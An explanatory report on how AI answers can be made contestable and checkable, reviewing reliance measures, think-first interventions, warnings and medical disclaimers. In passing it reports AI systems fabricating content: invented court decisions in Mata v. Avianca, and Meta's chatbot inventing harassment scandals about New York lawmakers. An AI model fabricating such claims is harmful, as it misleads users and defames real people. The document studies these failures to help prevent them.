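# Designing AI answers so that users can contest them and check them independently

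## What it means to contest or check an AI answer

Chatbots and other AI systems that answer questions are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Users have to decide whether to act on an answer. Contesting it means disputing it on stated grounds, and checking it means testing it against something other than the system that gave it. Researchers who study how people use AI want to know which features of an answer make contesting and checking possible, and whether those features help people make better decisions.

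Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot for the last day to appeal a property tax assessment. The chatbot might answer in any of four ways:

- "The deadline is 15 May."
- "The deadline is probably 15 May, but there is a fair chance that this date is wrong."
- "The deadline is 15 May. The county allows 45 days from the day it mails the assessment, and it mailed yours on 31 March."
- "The deadline is 15 May, according to the county's official notice," with a link to the notice.

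The homeowner can judge the bare answer only by a general impression of how reliable chatbots are. The word "probably" is a confidence flag, a wording that puts a likelihood on one answer. If the flag is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often such answers turn out right, it gives the homeowner a reason to call the county about this date. It doesn't show where the mistake might be.

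The answer with reasons gives the homeowner two statements to examine. The envelope is postmarked 20 March, and forty-five days from then is 4 May, so anyone who relied on 15 May would file eleven days late. But the homeowner can't use the envelope to check whether the chatbot made up the 45-day rule. The link lets the homeowner read the date on the county's own page without relying on the chatbot, as long as the page covers the right year and the homeowner opens it.

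Doubting, disputing and checking an AI answer are separate acts. Doubt is a loss of confidence that needs no evidence, and it leaves the homeowner without a date to rely on. A dispute needs a specific objection, such as "my notice went out on 20 March", so the answer must contain enough detail for the user to identify what is wrong. A check needs neither doubt nor an objection, since a careful person might look up every legal deadline out of habit, but it does need a source whose errors are unrelated to the chatbot's. Asking the same chatbot again is a poor check because whatever caused the mistake is probably still there.

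The homeowner is also free to ignore the chatbot, but a loan applicant cannot ignore a refusal issued by a bank's scoring program. The word "contestability" comes from settings like the applicant's, where a decision binds somebody who had no part in making it. A sound objection is worth little to the applicant unless someone with the power to reverse the refusal has to consider it. If the postmark settles the matter for the homeowner, however, the homeowner can file by 4 May whether or not the chatbot concedes the point. Some cases are mixed, as when a loan officer can overrule the program's recommendation but the applicant is still bound by the officer's decision.

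### Four possible outcomes

When a person is free to take an AI answer or leave it, there are four ways things can go.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. All three terms describe what people do, whatever they feel about the tool. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who overrelies by accepting AI-written code with a security hole in it. It also notes that the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be partly correct or a matter of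 opinion. The definitions therefore fit a question with one right answer, such as when a filing is due, much better than a judgment such as whether an appeal is worthwhile.

This report applies "overreliance" to single answers. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, apply it instead to a person's overall rate of accepting AI recommendations. By their definition, someone who accepts 90% of the recommendations from an AI that is right 70% of the time overrelies, because some of those acceptances must be mistakes.

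Staying in the two good cells takes discrimination, the ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones. People can do this only if wrong answers differ noticeably from right ones. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that when errors are random and undetectable, the most accurate policy is to accept everything from an AI that outperforms you on average and nothing from one that does worse. Designers add flags, reasons and links to try to make wrong answers easier to notice.

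### Two measures

The grid has a weakness as a measuring tool. If the homeowner already believed the deadline was 15 May, and the chatbot agrees, then acceptance tells us nothing about the chatbot's influence. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. They drop the cases in which person and AI agreed at the start, and compute two shares from the rest:

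- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right, the share the user ends up getting right.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the user holds firm.

Each runs from 0 to 1, and a user who discriminated perfectly would score 1 on both.

Some invented numbers show how they work. A user answers 100 yes-or-no questions about deadlines and gets 60 right, while the AI gets 70 right. They agree on 60 questions, 45 where both are right and 15 where both are wrong, so the user sees no reason to change those answers. Of the other 40, only the AI is right on 25 and only the user is right on 15. The table gives the results for plain answers and for answers with either of two imaginary devices, one that merely persuades and one that helps the user spot errors.

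| | Plain answers | Persuasive device | Informative device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI was right (25 cases): user ends up right | 10 (40%) | 20 (80%) | 15 (60%) |
| Only the user was right (15 cases): user holds firm | 12 (80%) | 6 (40%) | 14 (93%) |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 73 | 89 | 76 |
| Final answers that are right | 67 | 71 | 74 |

With plain answers, relative AI reliance is 10/25, or 40%, and relative self-reliance is 12/15, or 80%. Final accuracy is 45 + 10 + 12 = 67, better than the user alone and worse than the AI alone. A user who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would have reached 85.

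The persuasive device raises accuracy to 71, which would look like a success in an experiment that measured only accuracy. But the user now gives in to wrong advice nine times instead of three. The user's rate of accepting opposing advice has risen by 40 percentage points both when the advice is right (from 40% to 80%) and when it is wrong (from 20% to 60%), so the user has become easier to convince but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

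Signal detection theory separates these two things. Its usual index of discrimination, d′, converts each acceptance rate into a position on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other. d′ is about 0.59 for both plain answers and the persuasive device, and about 1.75 for the informative device.

### What people do in experiments

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used signal detection to interpret ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. They could tell right advice from wrong, but only weakly, and on the whole they accepted too little. The AI disagreed with them and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in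 13%. By these figures, people lost roughly 14 correct decisions in every hundred by rejecting right advice and fewer than 3 by accepting wrong advice.

People can also rely too much on AI advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o on tasks that included hard logic questions from the American law school admission test. Right and wrong advice were equally likely. In the group that saw ordinary answers with a short justification, people followed helpful advice 66% of the time and unhelpful advice 56% of the time. (The researchers also counted advice as unhelpful when the user and the model had chosen different wrong options.) These participants had got only about a third of the questions right unaided, and the advice came with fluent arguments. People who have little to set against an argument may well accept it more readily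 than a dermatologist looking at a lesion would.

Bo and colleagues also divide the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often, and the ratio for ordinary answers was 1.17. The ratio is handy, but it can fall just because both rates rise. In the invented example, the persuasive device lowers it from 2 to 1.33 while d′ stays the same. It is safer to look at the two rates side by side.

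Both measures require the user to answer first, which is not how most people use a chatbot. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that giving an initial answer makes people think, so overreliance may be worse outside the laboratory. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people can anchor on their first guess, which would push the results towards underreliance.

### Why agreement and trust are poor substitutes

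Many experiments report simpler measures that don't account for whether the AI was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Eight reported how often users agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often users switched to its answer. In the invented example, agreement rises from 73 to 89 with the device that triples overreliance, but only to 76 with the one that nearly eliminates it.

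Accuracy looks like a better test, and Schoeffer and colleagues show with a little algebra why it can mislead too. Let the AI be right with probability *p*, and let a user who cannot tell right from wrong accept a share *A* of its recommendations at random. On yes-or-no questions, the user is right after accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, so the expected accuracy is

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1) × *A*.

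Suppose an AI chooses between two options and is right 70% of the time, and a user accepts 70% of its recommendations regardless of whether they are right. The user will be right 58% of the time, with 49% coming from accepting correct recommendations and 9% from rejecting wrong ones. Each further ten points of acceptance adds four points of accuracy, up to 70% for a user who accepts everything. So if an AI is right more than half the time, anything that makes users more compliant will tend to make them more accurate, even if they understand nothing. But they will not, on average, do better than the AI alone, so a design feature that only increases compliance gives no reason to involve a person.

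Interventions with opposite effects can even produce the same accuracy. In another of Schoeffer and colleagues' constructed cases, users start at 50% accuracy with the same 70%-accurate AI, and two interventions each raise their accuracy to 60%. With one, users accept only 30% of the AI's recommendations, all of them correct. With the other, they accept 90% and reject only correct recommendations.

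People who see an AI's explanations can still decide about as accurately as if they had accepted its recommendations at random. Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) in which people saw an AI's recommendations with explanations. The AI was right about 67% of the time. Participants accepted 85.9% of its recommendations, and 61.5% of their final decisions were right. Accepting the same share of recommendations at random would have given about 62.5%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised its appropriate-reliance score by a few points, but their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

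An intervention that makes people suspicious of everything will reduce overreliance, so a researcher who measures only overreliance will mistakenly report progress. Bo and colleagues found that three interventions reduced overreliance in at least some conditions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, because people also passed up good advice.

Reported trust is even further from the target, because it is an attitude. Schemmer and colleagues observe that a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that the advice is the best option available. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more did follow it more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. How often people follow the AI also doesn't show whether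 they follow it when it is right.

People can also come to trust an AI less without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in scientific papers and marks the claims that lack any. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text using this interface and an ordinary one with source citations. They reported significantly less trust in the AI after using the new interface, but their reliance, which the study inferred from how little they changed the text, showed no such drop. With 26 people and a time limit, the study could have missed a modest change in behaviour. It attributes the continued reliance to the effort that editing would have taken.

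Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment had the reverse pattern. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the reviews they saw. One group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 38.87% in that group against 29.59% without highlights, while average trust was practically the same, at 4.40 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale. Relative self-reliance was slightly lower with highlights, at 69.45% against 71.87%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues take this as a sign that the highlights did more than raise acceptance in general, which would have lowered self-reliance as well. They may be right, but the rise in relative AI reliance only just reached significance (p = 0.05), and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest general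 rise in acceptance.

### What the 2026 review found

Even studies that set out to measure appropriate reliance often measure different things. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten use the simple grid, ten use Schemmer and colleagues' two shares, and two use a scheme based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the user. These measures can give very different results for the same answers. In the invented example with plain answers, the user's final answer matches the AI's on 18 of the 30 questions the AI got wrong, so the grid gives an overreliance rate of 60%. But the user had already made 15 of those 18 mistakes unaided. Schemmer and colleagues' measure excludes those 15 questions, which gives a rate of 3 in 15, or 20%.

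This is a reason to be cautious about the review's tally of what works. Raees and Papangelis count seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative ones and six cases of no explicit effect. The positive list includes second opinions and think-first steps, which make users reason before they see or accept the AI's answer. Several common kinds of explanation, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, are listed as having no explicit effect. The negative list includes difficult tasks and a bad first impression of the AI, which are circumstances more than design features.

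This kind of count gives small and large experiments the same weight. Twenty of the 22 studies also recruited novices, mostly online crowdworkers, often for tasks in which they had no stake. The count is enough to reject the idea that adding information to an answer reliably improves decisions, but not to rank the devices. Raees and Papangelis also say this research has under-explored the ability to contest or change the AI's advice. Most participants could accept or override a recommendation but could not tell the AI what it had got wrong.

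## What leads users to check an answer

When a chatbot makes a claim that can be checked, users usually move on without questioning it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 cases in which a user replied to a chatbot's answer. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of those replies.

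The conversations come from two public collections. ShareChat holds conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users shared publicly, and WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations that users opted to contribute. Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort users' replies. They count "Where does it say that?" as checking the answer, and a reply that the notice gives a different date as challenging it. Checking in this sense is not independent, because the user is asking the same chatbot.

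The records don't show clicks or outside searches. A user who confirmed the answer in a second tab and carried on would count as accepting it, and a user who read the answer and left is missing, because the data include only cases where the user replied. The 28.7% is therefore a poor guide to how often people check answers by any means. Biswas and Lin also didn't know which answers were wrong, so they can't say whether those were the ones users questioned. One human coder reviewed 200 replies of each kind and agreed with the model on 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

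Users often had little to inspect. About 31.9% of the answers they were responding to appealed to an outside authority, such as research, reports or experts, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The software that searched for appeals to authority picked up some false positives, and correcting for the error rate found in a small audit lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1. Some users may also have seen links that are missing from the records, since the ChatGPT and Gemini exports have no separate field for sources.

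The wording of an answer was only weakly related to what users did next. When an answer contained a hedge, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. Users checked and challenged answers with a web address clearly more often, though this may be because chatbots supply links on subjects that people already argue about. Biswas and Lin could predict users' replies better from the opening topic, the purpose of the request and the stage of the conversation than from the features of the answer, but both sets of predictions were only a little better than guessing (0.592 and 0.551, where guessing scores 0.5).

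Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most heavily questioned tenth questioned about 70% of the answers or more. Of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 14.0% fell in this group, compared with 5.2% of those that began with writing. One likely reason is that using a technical answer often tests it. A user who runs a suggested command and sees an error message knows at once that something is wrong, while checking the facts in a paragraph of prose takes separate work.

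### When a check is worth the trouble

A check pays if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost:

chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of checking.

Suppose 14% of a chatbot's answers to some kind of question are wrong, a check catches nine errors in ten, and each check takes three minutes. Checking is worthwhile if 0.14 × 0.9 × the loss from an error is more than three minutes, so an error would have to lose the user more than about 24 minutes. If only 1% of the answers are wrong, the loss would have to be more than about 5.5 hours.

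By this reckoning, the homeowner with the tax appeal should call the county even if the chatbot is wrong only once in a hundred times, as long as missing the appeal would be worse than losing most of a day's work. Somebody who wants to know which year a film came out probably shouldn't bother. By the same reasoning, people who use a more accurate chatbot have good reason to check less. They may therefore check less without being careless, although the remaining errors will more often go unnoticed.

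Checking is much more efficient when users know which answers are doubtful. Suppose 14 of 100 answers are wrong, and the chatbot flags 20 answers as uncertain, including 10 of the wrong ones. The other 80 contain 4 errors. If a check takes 3 minutes and catches 90% of errors, a flagged answer is worth checking when an error would waste more than about 7 minutes, and an unflagged one when it would waste more than about 67 minutes. If every error wastes 30 minutes, checking all 100 answers takes 300 minutes and saves 378, a net gain of 78. Checking only the flagged answers takes 60 minutes and saves 270, a net gain of 210.

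The formula doesn't account for checks that mislead, as when the homeowner finds last year's notice and rejects a correct date. It also doesn't account for losses that fall on someone other than the person who has to check the answer.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations failed to reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed fixed biases in human thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had been too much work to check. In a reading-comprehension task, for example, reading the AI's argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage itself. The explanation saves no effort, so people either do the task themselves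 or accept the AI's answer.

In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who saw an explanation overrelied as much as people who saw only the AI's answer. On harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, the explanation reduced overreliance. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on an explanation when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to understand.

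These results fit the formula well, but mazes are unusually easy to check because anyone can confirm a proposed route by following it. Confirming the county's 45-day rule requires outside knowledge.

### Misjudging the chance of error

People also skip checks that are clearly worth making. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Biswas and Lin cite, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions invented by an AI system. Looking up a decision takes minutes, and the lawyers had a great deal to lose. One possible explanation for such cases is that people decide whether to check based on how likely an error seems, and a fluent answer can make an error seem unlikely.

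People often look something up because they feel they don't know it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on what happens to that feeling when an AI answer is available. Participants got six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to AI advice.

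Marcoccia and colleagues arranged for the AI's advice to be wrong. When an AI is usually right, a person who stops saying "I don't know" and accepts its answer may be acting sensibly, and an experiment can't distinguish this from uncritical acceptance. The researchers therefore asked about visual details so minor that people seldom write about them online. Step 3.5 Flash, the language model they used, got almost all of these wrong. It answered live in the first experiment, while in the others participants saw one of three saved answers to each question. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered correctly, except on the hardest question.

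Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, a news report for The Next Web, put three of the results side by side as though they came from one comparison. They come from different ones:

| | Without AI | With AI | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 44% | 3% | Second experiment, 310 people |
| Answered correctly | 27.5% | 9.2% | Groups with no money at stake, pooled |
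| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | Third experiment, no money at stake |

The 44% is the highest starting share in the five experiments. In the other four, people who had no AI advice and no money at stake declined between 17% and 36% of the questions. With AI advice, the share always fell to between 1% and 6%, even when the advice appeared automatically.

The 9.2% can't be an estimate of how much chatbots harm accuracy in general, because this AI was wrong nearly every time and anyone who followed it would do badly. But people without AI got over a quarter of the questions right, so many people with AI must have replaced answers that they knew or could have worked out with the AI's.

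Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the fourth experiment, which reminded participants of the payments with every question, people with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those without money at stake. They also declined 8% of the questions rather than 2% and got 16% right rather than 11%. At those rates, a person with AI would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions, while a person without AI would lose about 3 cents.

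If we read the confidence ratings as probabilities, people without AI put their chance of being wrong at about 70%, and people with AI put theirs at about 24%. This suggests that people with AI would consider the three-minute check described earlier worthwhile only when about 14 minutes were at stake. But nearly 90% of their answers were wrong, so the check is worthwhile once about 4 minutes are at stake.

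Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone consulted another source, so they measured willingness to withhold an answer rather than checking itself. They also point out that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses decline as much when the AI is usually right. If they did, that would often be good.

Shaw and Nave (2026) ran a related set of experiments that varied whether the AI was right. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for letting an AI's answer override one's own thinking. In their experiment with 359 people, participants followed the AI's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they acted on it in only a small share of cases.

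### Making people think first

If seeing an AI's answer makes people feel that they know enough, one remedy is a step that makes them think before accepting it, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Designers of AI tools can delay the AI's answer, ask users for their own answer first, show the reasoning without the conclusion, or ask users what could be wrong with the answer.

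These steps reduce the effort of checking, but none of them adds information about whether the AI is right. A person who has already worked out an answer has done most of the thinking that checking requires, and if the AI's answer differs from theirs, they have a specific reason to look again.

In *To Trust or to Think*, an influential early study, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and it identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. The analysis covered 199 people.

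When the AI picked out the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they had a think-first step. With such a step, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people without AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the think-first steps undid only part of the damage from the wrong suggestions. On the full decision, which also included choosing a good replacement, people followed wrong suggestions 30% of the time without a think-first step and 26% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

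The steps made no difference to accuracy across all the meals. People found the right ingredient 56% of the time when they saw suggestions immediately and 57% of the time with a think-first step, compared with 42% with no AI. With the steps, people did better when the suggestion was wrong but seem to have done worse when it was right, and Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the results the same way. The three steps worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people wait over giving them a button.

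### Hidden answers and other interventions compared

Bo and colleagues compared several interventions on the same questions. Besides the group that saw ordinary GPT-4o answers, one group saw a reminder to verify the information under every answer. Another saw highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. For a third group, the researchers removed the conclusion and left the reasoning, so participants had to work out which option it supported. These are the results for the law school admission questions:

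| | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Hidden conclusion | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Hiding the conclusion reduced overreliance by 19 percentage points. People also followed helpful advice 8 points less often, but this drop and the improvement in the ratio (p = 0.09) could both be due to chance. The plain reminder did best and was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). That result is fragile because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and each participant answered only two of these questions. People may also stop noticing a reminder they see every day.

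In the second task, participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. The advice laid out the steps of a calculation but omitted the last one, and hiding the conclusion this way backfired. Participants moved their estimates towards helpful advice 67% of the time, down from 91% with ordinary answers, and towards unhelpful advice 57% of the time, down from 85%. If we count only moves of more than half the distance to the advice, they followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often, at 45%. Omitting the last step made the advice harder to accept blindly, but it also made the advice more work to use, and Bo and colleagues suggest that people who were content with their own guess didn't think the remaining arithmetic was worth doing.

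Because every group answered first, the experiment can't show the effect of answering first. Withholding part of an answer has also had mixed results elsewhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot conversations, cites an experiment in which people were less likely to rely on an AI's wrong answers when it showed a partial solution than when it gave no explanation, and less likely still when it showed the complete solution.

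### Asking what could be wrong

Chatbots increasingly show a plan before they carry out a long task, and a user who approves a bad plan will get a bad result. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans, and drafts based on them, for five writing tasks such as summarising a news article. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps). One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

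People who looked for assumptions accepted the faulty plans least often, and people who got the "what if" question accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no question. The experiment therefore gives some reason to choose the question about assumptions over the "what if" question, but little reason to think that either is better than asking no question.

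The raw scores favour the assumptions question, but the statistical model that Ghosh and colleagues fitted to adjust for differences between people and tasks does not. In that model, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. The model also has people doing better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, while the raw scores have them doing worse. A mistake in how the researchers coded accuracy for the model could explain both reversals, and correcting it would then favour the assumptions question, but the published results don't show whether they made one.

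### Who puts up with the extra work

People tend to dislike, or at least rate lower, the interventions that make them work harder. Participants in the meal experiment found the system more complex with a think-first step (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The more they liked and trusted a version of the system, the worse they did when its suggestions were wrong. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people rated the advice as less helpful with each of the three interventions. Hiding the conclusion also took up their time. On the jar task, it nearly doubled the ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the first guess.

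People can also like a feature that doesn't help them, which makes their preferences a poor guide to what does. Ghosh and colleagues' participants rated the two questions combined as most helpful, but the combination did not measurably improve their feedback. In separate interviews with 12 people, one described the assumptions question as "more annoying than helpful", and another said that the "what if" question had interrupted their thinking. Both complaints matter more for a product than for an experiment, because paid participants have to finish the steps, while customers can switch to a chatbot that doesn't have them.

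The steps may also help least the people who are least inclined to think things through. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoyed demanding mental work more, gained more from the think-first steps. *AI Watchdog* cites a similar pattern in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three think-first steps did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

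## General warnings that AI can be wrong

Many chatbots show a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" on the same screen as their answers. Reading it takes far less time than a think-first step. But because the same warning appears with every answer, it can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose again that 86 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right and 14 are wrong. By Bayes' rule, seeing a notice should change the odds that an answer is right as follows:

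odds after = odds before × (chance of the notice with a right answer ÷ chance of the notice with a wrong answer).

A general warning appears with every answer, right or wrong, so the odds of an answer being right stay at 86 to 14. If the warning appeared with only 10 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, an answer that carried it would have even odds of being right.

A general warning can still inform someone who thought chatbots never made mistakes, but it gives no error rate. "AI can make mistakes" is true of a chatbot that gets one answer in a thousand wrong and of one that gets half of them wrong. By the earlier formula, a three-minute check that catches nine errors in ten is worthwhile for the first chatbot only if an error would waste more than about 55 hours, and for the second if it would waste more than about 7 minutes.

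Otherwise, a warning can only remind users to check answers or make them more reluctant to accept any answer. Reluctance helps users who accept too many answers and hurts those who accept too few. The imaginary user who saw plain answers followed the AI in 10 of the 25 cases where only the AI was right and in 3 of the 15 where only the user was right. If a warning halved the rate at which this user followed wrong answers, but didn't change how well the user could tell right answers from wrong ones, the user would follow the AI in only about 6 of the 25 cases, and final accuracy would fall from 67% to about 65%. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people already lost far more by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice, so extra reluctance would probably have made their decisions worse.

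A reminder to check is more promising, because checking can separate right answers from wrong ones, which the reminder alone can't do. Whether it helps depends on users having a good way to check and bothering to use it.

### Medical disclaimers

Models also write warnings into their answers, most familiarly on medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 17 language models on 500 questions of the kind patients type into search engines, asking each model every question three times. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it included a statement like "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Advice to see a doctor did not count, because it does not mention the model's own limits.

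| Year of the model's release | Models | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Range or notable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | 6% to 16.5% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 57.2% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | 0% to 2.1% |

Disclaimers did decline, but less steadily than the averages suggest. The starting figure comes from a single model. Gemini 1.5 Flash also raises the 2024 average, which would be about 1.3% without it, so most models had nearly stopped giving disclaimers by then. Sharma and colleagues tested all the models in early 2025 through programming interfaces, which don't show the permanent notices that companies put in their apps. An app user might therefore have seen a general warning beside an answer that the study counted as having none.

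The study also covers medical images, but its headline figure for them is doubtful. It reports that disclaimer rates fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But one of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The four models' published rates average about 10%.

A later study, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026), seems at first to contradict these findings. In July 2025, four models each answered 227 real queries from an online medical service. Of the 908 answers, 97% told the patient to consult a medical professional, and fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor a referral.

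Most of the gap comes from what each study counted. The scale in Reis runs from no disclaimer, through a general disclaimer, to three strengths of advice to see a doctor, and each answer gets the highest level it reaches. An answer that says only "make an appointment with your GP" scores near the top, while Sharma and colleagues would record it as having no disclaimer. The questions also differed, since everyone in the later study described undiagnosed symptoms and had not yet seen a doctor in person, so a referral was often the obvious advice. The two results are compatible because, by 2025, models had largely stopped saying that they weren't doctors but still sent people to one. Neither study covers the models people use in late 2026.

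Because these statements vary from one answer to the next, users could learn something from them that they can't learn from a constant notice. In the Reis data, all four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent symptoms. Of 160 answers to high-urgency queries, only 4 lacked a plain recommendation to see a professional, and of 308 answers to low-urgency queries, 15 told the patient to seek help urgently. But the urgency of a symptom is different from the chance that the answer is wrong, and the study didn't assess whether the advice was correct.

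Sharma and colleagues found that models that read medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that any one model attached disclaimers to its own mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo's use of disclaimers varied widely by topic. It included them in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions, though there is little reason to think its answers about drugs were almost always right.

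Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. According to the argument from odds, only the adaptation could help a user tell one answer from another, because every answer would have a disclaimer.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

Few experiments bear directly on general warnings, and their results disagree. Reis cites two. In Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025), disclaimers alone had little effect on how people perceived AI-written content or on what they did. In Bickmore and colleagues (2021), people who heard a disclaimer from a conversational assistant were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. That is useful when the assistant is wrong, but otherwise it may lead to an unnecessary appointment.

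Bo and colleagues' reminder to verify had some success, though the result was fragile. This is what we would expect if the reminder made some people think again. If it had made them more reluctant to follow AI advice in general, they would also have followed helpful advice less often.

That experiment was too short to show what happens after people have seen the same reminder many times, and evidence on repeated exposure to AI notices is limited. CCIA (2026), a trade association of computer and communications firms, argues that people learn to ignore a warning they see constantly, and cites research on website cookie notices and on nurses who work among medical alarms. Both comparisons are imperfect. A cookie notice interrupts people and asks them to click. An alarm sounds only some of the time, so a nurse who ignores it may miss real information about a patient, whereas someone who stops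 noticing "AI can make mistakes" misses only a general reminder.

In *NY* (2026), a letter on behalf of financial technology companies, the American Fintech Council adds that people who heed a constant warning may distrust accurate information, such as their own payment details. Some customers might ignore the notice while others become too wary, but nobody knows in what proportions.

### New York's warning bill

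Both letters asked New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to veto a bill that would have required general warnings. The bill grew out of an incident in April 2024. A tipster had found that typing a state lawmaker's name and the words "sexual harassment" into Meta's chatbot produced a detailed, invented scandal. Reporters tried it with more than a dozen lawmakers and got similar stories for most of them, according to City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024). The chatbot described investigations that never took place and named one state senator who doesn't exist.

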